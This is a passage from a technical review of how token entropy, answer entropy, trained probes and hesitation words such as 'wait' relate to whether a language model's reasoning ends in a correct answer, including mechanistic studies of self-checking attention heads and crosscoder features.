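In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 responses to each of 500 MATH problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that writes fairly short solutions. They summarised each response's token entropies in three ways.

| Measure | Average, right responses (nats) | Average, wrong responses (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
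| Largest jump between neighbouring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Peak entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

Ding and colleagues computed all three AUROCs from finished responses. An operator could track each measure while the model writes, but the paper gives no scores for partial responses. The peak and the largest jump can rise but never fall as a response gets longer, so they partly measure length.

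Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, compared how entropy changes during right and wrong traces from reasoning models on the 2024 AIME. The running mean of entropy, averaged over each group, fell more sharply for right traces. A running mean is available at every token, but they stretched all traces to the same length, which requires knowing where each one ends. They also pooled the problems, so the right traces come disproportionately from the easier ones, and they reported no AUROC.

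Jiang, Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as more frequent and larger drops from one token to the next. Over a whole trace, the drops add up to the rises plus the difference between the first and last values, so a trace with many large drops also has many large rises. But Ding and colleagues found that the largest rises were bigger in wrong responses. The averaged curves support the narrower claim that entropy declines more overall in right traces.

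Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tested prefixes of reasoning traces as well as whole traces. They reduced each trace's uncertainty curve to its early, middle and late averages, its slope and how closely it followed a straight line, then trained a small classifier on these features to predict whether the answer was correct. With whole traces, the classifier's AUROC on GSM8K ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across five small models. With only the first 300 tokens, it reached 0.801 for the best model.

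Many GSM8K solutions are over by then, so the classifier may often have had the complete solution, which would not be early detection. Another chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averages 235 tokens per solution in an experiment described below. Each problem also had only one trace, so differences in problem difficulty may account for part of the AUROC.

### Comparing responses to the same problem

Problem difficulty also affects the REWIND AUROCs, because fewer than 1 percent of the right–wrong pairs come from the same problem. Ding and colleagues separately compared right and wrong responses to the same problem. The model gave both kinds of response for 463 of the 500 problems, and in 88 percent of these the wrong responses had higher average entropy. The average increase was 112 percent and the median was 84 percent.

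So entropy carries information about the attempt in this model, but the 88 percent figure makes the relationship look stronger than it is. The figure comes from comparing averages over several responses, which are much less noisy than single responses. If a problem had ten right and ten wrong responses, with scores following bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.64 for single responses would be enough to produce 88 percent.

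The results for reasoning models are weaker. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and two Gemma 4 models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. For every model and every measure of certainty, average certainty ranked questions by the model's success rate better than it ranked responses to the same question. Entropy was near or below chance at ranking responses to the same question for all the models except the smaller Gemma.

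Other summaries of the same probabilities did better for three of those four models. One such summary, self-certainty, averages −log p over the 20 most likely tokens, so it is high when all but the top token are very unlikely. For GPT-OSS-20B, every measure performed near chance.

Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about whether that particular response was right was concentrated near the end. Low entropy early in a trace mostly indicates that the question is easy, and Bulut's controls suggested the same about the signal that early probes detect.

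### Following the distribution of answers

Uncertainty about the answer is closer to what an operator wants to know than uncertainty about the next word, but measuring it takes more computation. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) samples five continuations after each step of a solution and computes the entropy of the five answers.

Suppose the right answer is 47, as in the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5. After the first step, three continuations answer 47, one answers 41 and one answers 53. The entropy is

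−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.37 bits

After the second step, four answer 47 and one answers 41, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. After the third, all five answer 47 and the entropy is 0. Zhao calls a trajectory like this monotone. The definition also covers trajectories that stay level, so a problem counts as monotone if all five continuations agree from the start.

Zhao tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems. The 221 solutions (73.7 percent) whose entropy fell monotonically were right 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for the others. Answering only those 221 would raise accuracy by 5.8 points over the 63.0 percent for all 300, while keeping the same number of solutions with the lowest final entropy would raise it by 2.2 points. The total fall in entropy didn't predict correctness. Zhao concludes that the shape of the trajectory matters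 more than the size of the fall. The size may also be uninformative because answers to easy problems often agree from the start, which leaves little entropy to lose.

Difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. Zhao grouped the problems by how often three complete solutions agreed, and the gap stayed between 18 and 24 points in every group. But monotonicity is only a modest predictor, with an AUROC of 0.59. Ranking solutions from shortest to longest did equally well across all levels of coverage.

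The size of the effect is also uncertain. Three more runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points instead of 22. On the full GSM8K test set, the gap was 11.5 points and the same model got about 90 percent of problems right. It got only 63 percent right in the first experiment, which is too large a drop to come from randomly sampling 300 problems, so something else about that experiment must have been different. On 500 MATH problems, the gap was 33.3 points, but only 27 percent of solutions were monotone.

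Zhao also reports that the calibration of token probabilities worsens during a solution, with an ECE of 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth. The confidence score is σ(ℓ + 1.5), where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in a step. Since ℓ can't be above zero, the score can't exceed 0.818, and at the first step it was between 0.802 and 0.818 for every problem. The ECE is therefore the gap between about 0.81 and the share of right answers. It rises because only a few dozen solutions have eight steps, and only about half of those are right. This shows that long solutions fail more often, which is a weaker finding than token probabilities becoming less reliable during a solution.

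These solutions averaged about five steps. A reasoning model's trace can contain dozens of rechecks, so a rule that allows no rise would probably exclude nearly every trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measured answer entropy in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B by forcing eight answers at each of four points in a trace. Entropy fell in a very similar way at every level of difficulty and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

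### When falling entropy means a better answer

Entropy falls as the continuations converge on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the example above, they converged on 47, the right answer. If the second set of answers had instead been one 47 and four 41s, and the third five 41s, the entropies would still have been 1.37, 0.72 and 0 bits, but the share of right answers would have fallen from 60 to 20 percent and then to zero.

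Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, set out a condition that links falling entropy to correctness. For step k they define

δₖ = answer entropy before the step − answer entropy after it

Δₖ = log (probability of a right answer after the step / probability before it)

The assumption is that, for every k at which entropy can fall, the average of Δₖ over the steps with δₖ > 0 is positive. This means that steps that make the model more certain also make the right answer more likely on average. An individual step can still make the model more certain while making the right answer less likely, and the assumption does not restrict steps that raise entropy.

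With two possible answers, entropy is highest at 50–50, so a small step lowers it exactly when the model moves towards the answer it already favours. Falling entropy means progress only if that answer is right; otherwise, the model is settling on a mistake. The assumption that falling entropy means progress therefore tends to hold where the model is usually right already, and to fail on the problems where a warning would be most useful.

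Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that the link between a model's uncertainty and its correctness comes from training. Pretraining rewards predictable text, whether or not it leads to right answers. Fine-tuning on correct solutions links the reasoning to right answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens that link.

Testing the assumption directly would take too much computation, so they used a correlation instead. At regular checkpoints in each trace, they sampled 16 continuations and estimated both the answer entropy and −log of the right answer's probability. A positive correlation means that the model becomes more certain as the right answer becomes more likely. They tested 16 models on four datasets, including the following:

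| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained only | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning usually raised the correlation. A pretrained Gemma model's correlation rose from negative to positive during fine-tuning on GSM8K solutions, which is good evidence that such training can create the link. But the pretrained Qwen models already had strong correlations on GSM8K, so pretraining can be enough.

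The reasoning model's poor figure on MATH may result from the experiment's 600-token limit on generation. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute such results to problems that are too hard for the model, but the limit is a simpler explanation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 3,917 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a MATH test set. Unfinished responses all count as the same "null" answer, so if all 16 continuations reach the limit, the entropy and the right answer's estimated share are both zero. If four of them then finish correctly, both rise. A model making steady progress could therefore get a strongly negative correlation. The experiment doesn't show whether the assumption holds for reasoning models on hard problems.

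### Confident wrong traces

The clearest counterexamples come from agents, which are models that can call tools and use the results. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded token entropy for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT on hard mathematics and science questions. They found long wrong traces with low average entropy, with and without tools. Entropy also often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

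They don't report how well entropy separated right from wrong traces overall, so these cases show that a trace can have low entropy and still be wrong, but not how often that happens. They also computed entropy from only the most likely tokens, which leaves out any probability spread over the rest. Repetition may explain some of the low averages, because text that repeats earlier text is easy to predict. A language model labelled the errors, and on one of the benchmarks it marked repetitive cycles in over a third of the wrong attempts by two of the agent systems.

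Ding and colleagues give a rough idea of how common confident errors are. Their method finds an entropy peak, goes back to a sharp rise just before it and regenerates the solution from there. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH to 77.6 percent. They found no clear entropy spike in about a third of the remaining failures, or 7.6 percent of all problems. Wrong responses also had lower entropy on problems the model usually got wrong than on problems it usually got right, so entropy is better at detecting occasional slips than repeated misconceptions.

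*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) took wrong responses and generated new continuations from 32-token windows with either high or low entropy, at similar positions in the response. Continuations from the high-entropy windows reached the right answer more often than those from the low-entropy windows, which tended to stay wrong.

The probability of the answer itself can also mislead. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) combined six signals in a linear score for choosing between answers. The weight on the answer token's log-probability was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of four models without reasoning. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the weight was −0.176 with reasoning on and +0.129 with it off. The paper proposes that by the end of a trace, this probability mostly reflects how firmly the trace has committed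 to an answer. But a negative weight doesn't prove that the signal is misleading by itself, because the other five signals may already account for its useful part.

### Costs compared with a trained probe

Computing token entropy takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to calculate the probabilities anyway. A linear probe also takes little computation to run, but someone must first collect and label traces from the model. Answer entropy needs no labels or access to the model's internals, as long as the operator can make the model continue from a prefix, but it requires generating extra text.

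| Signal | Access needed | Extra generation | Typical errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Next-token probabilities | None | Mistakes written without hesitation |
| Answer entropy | Continuations from a prefix | Several answers at each checkpoint | Wrong answers on which the samples agree |
| Trained probe | Hidden states and labelled traces | None | Mistakes unlike those in its training data |

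For Zhao's short solutions, computing answer entropy brought the total to about 1,500 tokens per problem, roughly six times the length of the solution. Sampling three complete solutions and keeping the problems on which they agreed most used 831 tokens per problem and did slightly better, with 70.6 percent accuracy at the same coverage. On a 10,000-token trace, sampling five continuations of normal length at a checkpoint every 1,000 tokens would add about 225,000 tokens. Forcing an immediate answer at each checkpoint would cut this to perhaps a thousand, but would miss any later change of answer.

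Few experiments compare these signals with a probe at the same point in a trace. David's did, and the probe clearly beat entropy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison after 48 tokens, in a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The mean and minimum token log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.530, and a probe on the hidden states had 0.683 (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 0.047 to 0.259). A probe that combined them also had 0.683. The log-probabilities may still have useful information to add, because the combined probe compressed all its inputs together and may have lost those two numbers among the many from the hidden states.

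## What words such as "wait" say about the coming answer

Anyone who can read a reasoning trace can count its hesitation words, whereas hidden states and next-token probabilities require access to the model's internals. "Wait" is the most studied of these words. It is more common in traces that end in a wrong answer, even though a model usually writes it just before rechecking or correcting a step.

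### Which words go with right and wrong answers

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of words such as "wait" instead of counting them. At every blank line in a trace, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. They averaged each word's probability over the blank lines in a trace, then averaged the results separately for right and wrong traces. If the model gives "wait" probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 at three blank lines, the trace scores 0.3 for "wait", whatever the model wrote there.

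The three models tested were all built on Qwen2.5-32B, and the problems came from MATH, GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B was trained on about 1,000 traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B was trained differently, and the details are largely undisclosed.

| Word after a blank line | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, right / wrong | s1.1-32B, right / wrong | QwQ-32B, right / wrong |
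|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 4.14% / 1.60% | 5.9% / 2.8% | 7.58% / 3.59% |
| "Alternatively" | 3.74% / 8.98% | 10.3% / 18.4% | 7.81% / 17.75% |
| "Wait" | 15.40% / 25.75% | 8.2% / 10.5% | not in the top five |

For QwQ, "wait" isn't among the five words most strongly associated with wrong answers. Even "the" is associated with right answers in the R1 distillation and with wrong ones in QwQ. These associations vary much less with model size. In R1 distillations with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, "wait" and "alternatively" are always the two words most strongly associated with wrong answers.

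The dependence on training makes sense because models mostly pick up "wait" from the text they are trained on. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of 14 open models fine-tuned on reasoning traces picked up the word. Another 18 open models had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from pretrained models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 still hardly ever wrote it. One of the 18, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, solved 91.4 percent of the MATH test problems and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In such a model, the absence of "wait" is no evidence about whether the answer is right.

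### Difficulty and the rate of "wait"

Differences in problem difficulty could produce Hwang and colleagues' result even if "wait" had no connection with success on any given problem. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 attempts right on easy problems, where it gives "wait" an average probability of 10 percent, and 30 of 100 right on hard problems, where the average is 30 percent. Suppose also that right and wrong attempts have the same average within each group. The 120 right attempts (90 easy, 30 hard) would then average 15 percent, and the 80 wrong ones (10 easy, 70 hard) would average 27.5 percent. These invented figures are close to the real ones for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

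Some models write "wait" more on harder problems. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three R1 distillations wrote it more on AIME than on MATH. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote it 75 percent more than the 14-billion-parameter one. These are raw counts, so the differences may partly reflect the longer traces that harder problems and smaller models produce. But Kou and colleagues found that the rate also rises in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 3.37 per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K to 4.75 on the 2024 AIME and 6.04 on the 2025 AIME.

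Difficulty may not fully explain why wrong traces contain more hedging words. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares the density of hedging words in right and wrong traces while controlling for the problem, the model and the length of the trace. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than right ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). On a second task, the estimate was 0.82, but the interval ran from −0.82 to 2.45. The density of self-corrections didn't differ significantly on either task.

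The same words may also mean different things on easy and hard problems. *ReasonOps* (2026) sorts the moves in a trace into committal ones, such as drawing an inference, and reflective ones, such as qualifying a claim. On easy problems, committal moves exceeded reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in right traces but only 7.5 in wrong ones, and this gap predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. On hard problems, the gap was 30.4 points in right traces and 34.9 in wrong ones, not a significant difference. Hesitation may therefore be a sign of trouble on an easy problem, but it is normal on a hard one. The case studies in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) include AIME problems on which "but", "alternatively" and "wait" may be more common in Qwen3-8B's right traces than in its wrong ones.

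Hwang and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem in one test. For each 2024 AIME problem, they sampled 32 answers, discarded the 20% in which the model assigned the most probability to words like "wait" relative to words like "therefore", and combined the rest. Out of 30 problems, this method solved two more than a plain majority vote for QwQ, one more for s1.1 and no more for the R1 distillation. These results are compatible with either a weak link between these probabilities and correctness among attempts at the same problem, or no link.

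"Wait" doesn't seem to cause the errors either, since blocking such words mostly lowered accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues blocked the words most associated with wrong answers, the R1 distillation's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent and QwQ's from 74.7 to 70.1 percent, while s1.1's rose by one point. Kim and colleagues blocked nine words of doubt in two R1 distillations, and accuracy dropped by around 10 percent, even though the models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "no" instead.

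A high rate of "wait" is therefore at best a modest warning that the answer may be wrong, and only when compared with the model's normal rate. In Kou and colleagues' most extreme case, a version of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6 after reinforcement learning. It also wrote the word more often on GSM8K (17.10) than on the much harder 2024 AIME (7.37), the opposite of what we would expect if the rate rose with difficulty. A cutoff chosen for one model, temperature or set of problems could easily fail on another.

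### What a single "wait" indicates

A single "wait" is mainly evidence about the step before it. Kou and colleagues tested this by copying a series of correct steps and adding one arithmetic error to the copy. They had the model continue both versions and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. OLMo-3 wrote it after 73.7 percent of the versions with an error and 25.4 percent of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning had raised both rates, from 47.1 and 19.9 percent respectively.

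The chance that a "wait" follows an error depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 steps in every 1,000 are wrong. At the later rates, "wait" would follow about 74 of the wrong steps and 229 of the 900 right ones. A step followed by "wait" would then have a 24 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 percent for all steps and about 4 percent for steps not followed by the word.

Kim and colleagues found many false alarms in ordinary reasoning traces. They looked at moments when a reasoning model expressed doubt although no contradiction or failed check had appeared, and had GPT-5 judge whether the model was on a wrong path. The share of cases GPT-5 judged to be on a wrong path ranged from 15.8 to 37.3 percent across models. The average was 24.4 percent, so about three quarters of the doubts interrupted reasoning that was going well.

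The absence of "wait" may be less reassuring than the 4 percent suggests, because models can miss their own errors more easily than inserted ones. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 93 traces in which small reasoning models had made a clear mistake. In 94.6 percent of the wrong steps, the model gave nearly every token it wrote a probability above about 0.95, compared with 38.1 percent of steps overall. This shows that a model can make a mistake without any sign of hesitation, though the contrast may be smaller on other problems, because the researchers picked ones on which small models do much worse than large ones.

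Errors and difficult steps make both "wait" and a wrong final answer more likely. But a "wait" that follows an error does not necessarily mean the final answer will be wrong, because the model now has a chance to correct the mistake. Among traces that already contain an error, those in which the model detects it may well end in a correct answer more often.

### Doubt as useful information

Kim and colleagues build a theory on this idea. They call "wait" and eight other words, including "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps", epistemic tokens because they often appear where a model expresses its uncertainty. They describe reasoning as "strategic information allocation", in which the model can either continue the calculation or write down a doubt at each step. If a mistaken path contains no obvious contradiction, continuing won't reveal the mistake, but a written doubt can prompt a check.

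They also give a mathematical result. Let H₀ be the entropy of the model's answer distribution at the start and η a lower target. Suppose that, while entropy is above the target, the model writes an epistemic token with probability at least ρ at each step, and that each such token lowers the entropy by at least δ. Then

expected steps to reach the target ≤ (H₀ − η)/(ρδ)

If the entropy starts at 2 bits, the target is 0.5 bits, ρ is 0.05 and δ is 0.1 bits, the bound is 1.5/0.005, or 300 steps.

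The weak point is the assumption that every epistemic token reduces uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, because the theory is supposed to explain whether such words help. The proof also assumes that no other step raises the entropy, and low entropy doesn't make the answer right. Attention heads read the hidden states at earlier positions, so a model could act on a doubt that never appears in the text, contrary to Kim and colleagues' argument that doubt can't influence later text unless the model writes it down.

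Their experiments are more persuasive. They took failed solutions by two pretrained models that seldom express doubt, cut them off at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. Around 15 percent of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. Almost none did when the models continued without the phrase from a cut 90 percent of the way through.

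Kim and colleagues tested only failed solutions, so they couldn't see how often the same phrase would turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that a forced "Wait" can raise or lower a model's chance of answering correctly. In that experiment, the model answered, received the "Wait", reasoned further and answered again, and the researchers estimated its chance of success from 20 samples each time. The chance sometimes rose from below 5 percent to nearly 100 percent within a few rounds, but in other cases it fell or stayed the same.

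### Hesitation and changes in the predicted answer

If hesitation reflects real uncertainty, it should be rarer when the model has already settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, using the attention probe that predicts which letter the model will choose. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisation, and compared how often these events occurred in the 215 traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more and in the other 307.

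| Events per reasoning step | Steady high confidence | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The events were a little over twice as common per step in the less confident traces. That supports a link between written hesitation and internal uncertainty, but a much weaker one than the paper's claim that such events occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's prediction. Steadily confident traces still contained one event every 50 steps. The two groups of traces also came from different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

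Boppana and colleagues then tested whether hesitation came within 10 steps before or after a belief shift, which they defined as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in windows without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, hesitation seemed to come before the shifts instead. Changing the window or the 20-point threshold altered the results substantially. A backtrack in the text is therefore not a reliable sign that the model's predicted answer has just changed or is about to.

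### Before and after the probability jump

Hwang and colleagues used the model's answer probabilities to distinguish two uses of "wait". They cut a trace at successive points, made the model answer at each one, and multiplied the probabilities it gave to the digits of the right answer. If the answer is 47 and the model gives "4" a probability of 0.8 and then "7" a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.72. In traces that reached the right answer, this product usually rose suddenly. They defined the probability jump as the point where the average of the next four products exceeds the average of the previous four by the most.

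The jump resembles Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary, except that it tracks the right answer instead of whichever answer the model settles on. A "wait" before the jump is a "rethink", as in "Wait, but in this case", and tends to extend or change the reasoning. A "wait" after the jump is a "recall", as in "Wait, but let me double-check", and tends to recheck an answer the model has already reached.

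The two 32-billion-parameter models trained on R1's reasoning differed in their use of "wait" before the jump. s1.1 wrote the word about one and a half times as often as the R1 distillation, but a "wait" from the R1 distillation was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points in the right answer's probability within the next 384 tokens. Hwang and colleagues suggest that s1.1 learned to copy the word without fully learning when to use it. They also note that their results are correlations and can't show that a particular "wait" caused the jump. An operator can't tell during a trace whether a "wait" comes before the jump, because locating the jump requires the right answer and the later text.

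After a model has reached an answer, rechecking seldom changes it. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that most reflections after the first candidate answer repeat it, and that usually fewer than 2 percent correct a wrong one. These later reflections took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also finds that reflection after an answer is mostly shallow and rarely leads to a substantive revision. Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often opens sentences with hedging words after the commitment boundary, even though its forced answer is already stable.

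The word "wait" can be useful early in a trace and wasteful later, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with one trace from a small Qwen model. A "wait" at token 54 led the model to detect that it had misread the problem, and another at token 103 led to a mild correction. A third, at token 1,273, led it to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which used about 700 more tokens. Relative to the other tokens in the trace, this late "wait" was also much less probable than the early ones. A single trace can't show how common this pattern is.

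### Early corrections and late clusters

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) is the largest study of position. It uses 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The same model, with its reasoning switched off, scored how strongly each line retracted or reworked something earlier. This measures backtracking more directly than counting "wait", though no human checked the scores against a standard.

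Nearly all the traces contained some backtracking, whether their answers were right or wrong. On the 2024 problems, the first moderate backtrack came after about 2,000 words in traces with right answers and 3,000 in traces with wrong ones, so an early backtrack is not a sign that the answer will be wrong. But traces with right answers were also much shorter, with a median of 5,752 words compared with 14,898, so their first backtrack probably came later as a share of the trace's length.

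The last twentieth of the trace looked very different. Moderate backtracks made up 4 to 5 percent of its lines in right traces and 21 to 25 percent in wrong ones. On the 2025 problems, the figures were about 3 percent and 13 to 15 percent. A model that is still reversing itself just before it answers is often wrong. But hard problems produce most of the wrong traces, so part of this difference may again reflect difficulty.

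Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also grouped backtracks into bursts, in which each backtrack starts within 500 words of the one before. Wrong traces on the 2024 problems averaged 4.78 bursts with at least two moderate backtracks, compared with 1.90 in right traces. This is about two and a half times as many, but the median wrong trace was also about two and a half times as long, so length could explain the difference. For more severe backtracks, the ratio was 3.3, which length explains less well. Wrong traces also had more bursts in 11 other combinations of model and dataset, though the differences were much smaller on GPQA-Diamond.

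It is less clear whether bursts can predict failure while a trace is still running, since nobody knows then which twentieth will be the last. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained a filter that used only the backtracks seen so far. At 2,000 words, it removed 21.7 percent of the 2024 traces and raised accuracy from 73.2 to 73.5 percent. The scoring may understate the benefit, because it seems to count a problem with no remaining traces as a failure. That would explain why a strict 2,000-word limit scored exactly 10.0 and 6.7 percent on the two exams, or 3 and 2 problems out of 30. At 12,000 words, the filter reached 79.4 and 69.3 percent, less than the 80.6 and 71.7 percent reached by discarding every longer trace.

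One "wait" early in a trace is therefore little reason to expect a wrong answer. Repeated reversals after many thousands of words are a better reason for concern, although the length of the trace may already provide most of that warning. Zhao and colleagues use a similar rule in a system where a small model does most of the reasoning. Hesitation words in several consecutive steps are one of its three triggers for bringing in a larger model.

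## Internal components that produce hesitation and self-checking

Traces that end in a wrong answer contain more hesitation words on average, but this doesn't show why models write them. A model might write "wait" because it has detected a possible mistake, or because it has learned to write the word at certain points, such as after a proposed answer, whether or not anything is wrong. To find out, several groups have searched for the attention heads and feedforward weights behind hesitation and self-checking, then switched them off or amplified them.

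### How a small model checks its answers in a number game

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded it for right answers and for using the required format. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, for example, the trained model tries combinations until it finds 40 × 14 / 20. It writes every attempt in the same form and ends it with a verdict, such as "(this works)" or "(not 28)".

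This regularity let Lee and colleagues read the hidden states just before each verdict. Linear probes on these states could tell whether the attempt had reached the target, with over 90 percent accuracy at most layers. The probes then helped them search the feedforward networks. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

output = Σ mⱼvⱼ

where the weights mⱼ depend on the input and the vectors vⱼ don't. In each layer, they picked the 50 vectors closest to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 closest to its "unsolved" direction. Under the logit lens, many of the later vectors promote words such as "yes", "correctly" and "success", or Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough".

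These vectors strengthen the model's verdict but don't determine it on their own. With the "solved" vectors switched off, "this" became less probable after a correct attempt but was still the model's most likely next word.

The comparison with the target seems to happen earlier, in the attention heads. After a right attempt, 33 of the model's 576 heads gave at least 10 percent of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "solved" vectors, then disabled them one at a time. Once three were disabled, all in layer 17, the model marked right attempts as wrong and kept searching, and most of the "solved" vectors became nearly inactive.

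The test used 300 problems that the model had solved, and counted only how often it then failed to recognise a success. A model that wrote "not" after every attempt would get a perfect score. The result therefore shows that the model needs these heads to recognise a match, but leaves open whether it needs them to recognise a mismatch. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different small sets, and disabling those also stopped the check, so the three heads are only part of the mechanism.

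### A general reasoning model, and problems without a target

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using a prompt with five worked Countdown examples. They found similar "success" and "failure" vectors, but no small set of decisive heads. They had to disable 351 of the model's 1,920 heads (18 percent) to make it reject nearly all correct attempts, and disabling that many could disrupt much besides checking. Even then, after marking a correct attempt as wrong, the model usually wrote "Wait" and corrected itself, so it could evidently still hesitate and check without those heads.

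Countdown is also an easy case because the prompt contains the number that the answer has to match. In most problems, the model has to check its answer against its own knowledge or a new calculation, and Lee and colleagues do not establish where in the network that happens.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) show how a check that only compares numbers can fail. They gave four small chat models short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and asked whether each was valid. Certain attention heads in the lower and middle layers responded to whether the two numbers' digits matched. When a solution gave the wrong answer, 16, in both places, these heads responded much as they did to a correct solution.

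A model got credit only if it classified both a flawed solution and its correct version correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B did this for about 60 percent of pairs when one number was wrong, but for only 12 percent when both numbers had the same error. All four models could compute the right sum every time. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, a probe could read that sum only in the higher layers, after the model had compared the numbers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the hidden state from layer 22 to layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

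When a reasoning model recalculates a sum in its trace, it writes the new result into the text, where attention heads in every layer can compare it with the old one. This may be one reason written rechecking can catch errors that a single pass through the network misses.

### Scoring features by their effect on "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, started from the word instead of the check. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model using a crosscoder, which extends an older tool, the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, called features, and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It reads both models' hidden states for the same token and computes one shared list of feature activations:

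f = ReLU(W_B h_B + W_R h_R + b)

Here h_B is the base model's hidden state and h_R is the reasoning model's. The crosscoder rebuilds each hidden state from f, using a separate set of directions for each model. Training penalises reconstruction errors and active features, so most entries of f are zero. A feature whose direction is long in one model and has almost zero length in the other belongs mainly to the first model.

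The crosscoder had 32,768 features and read the models after layer 15. The effect of a feature on "wait" is the amount by which the word's probability falls when the feature's activation is set to zero. Testing every feature this way would take too many runs, so Troitskii and colleagues used an approximation:

effect of feature j ≈ fⱼ (vⱼ · g)

The vector vⱼ is the feature's direction in the reasoning model, and the gradient g measures how much the probability of "wait" changes for a small change in each entry of the hidden state. If the feature's activation fⱼ is 2 and vⱼ · g is 0.03, removing the feature would lower the probability of "wait" by about 6 percentage points. The researchers averaged these scores over 620 partial traces, each ending just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

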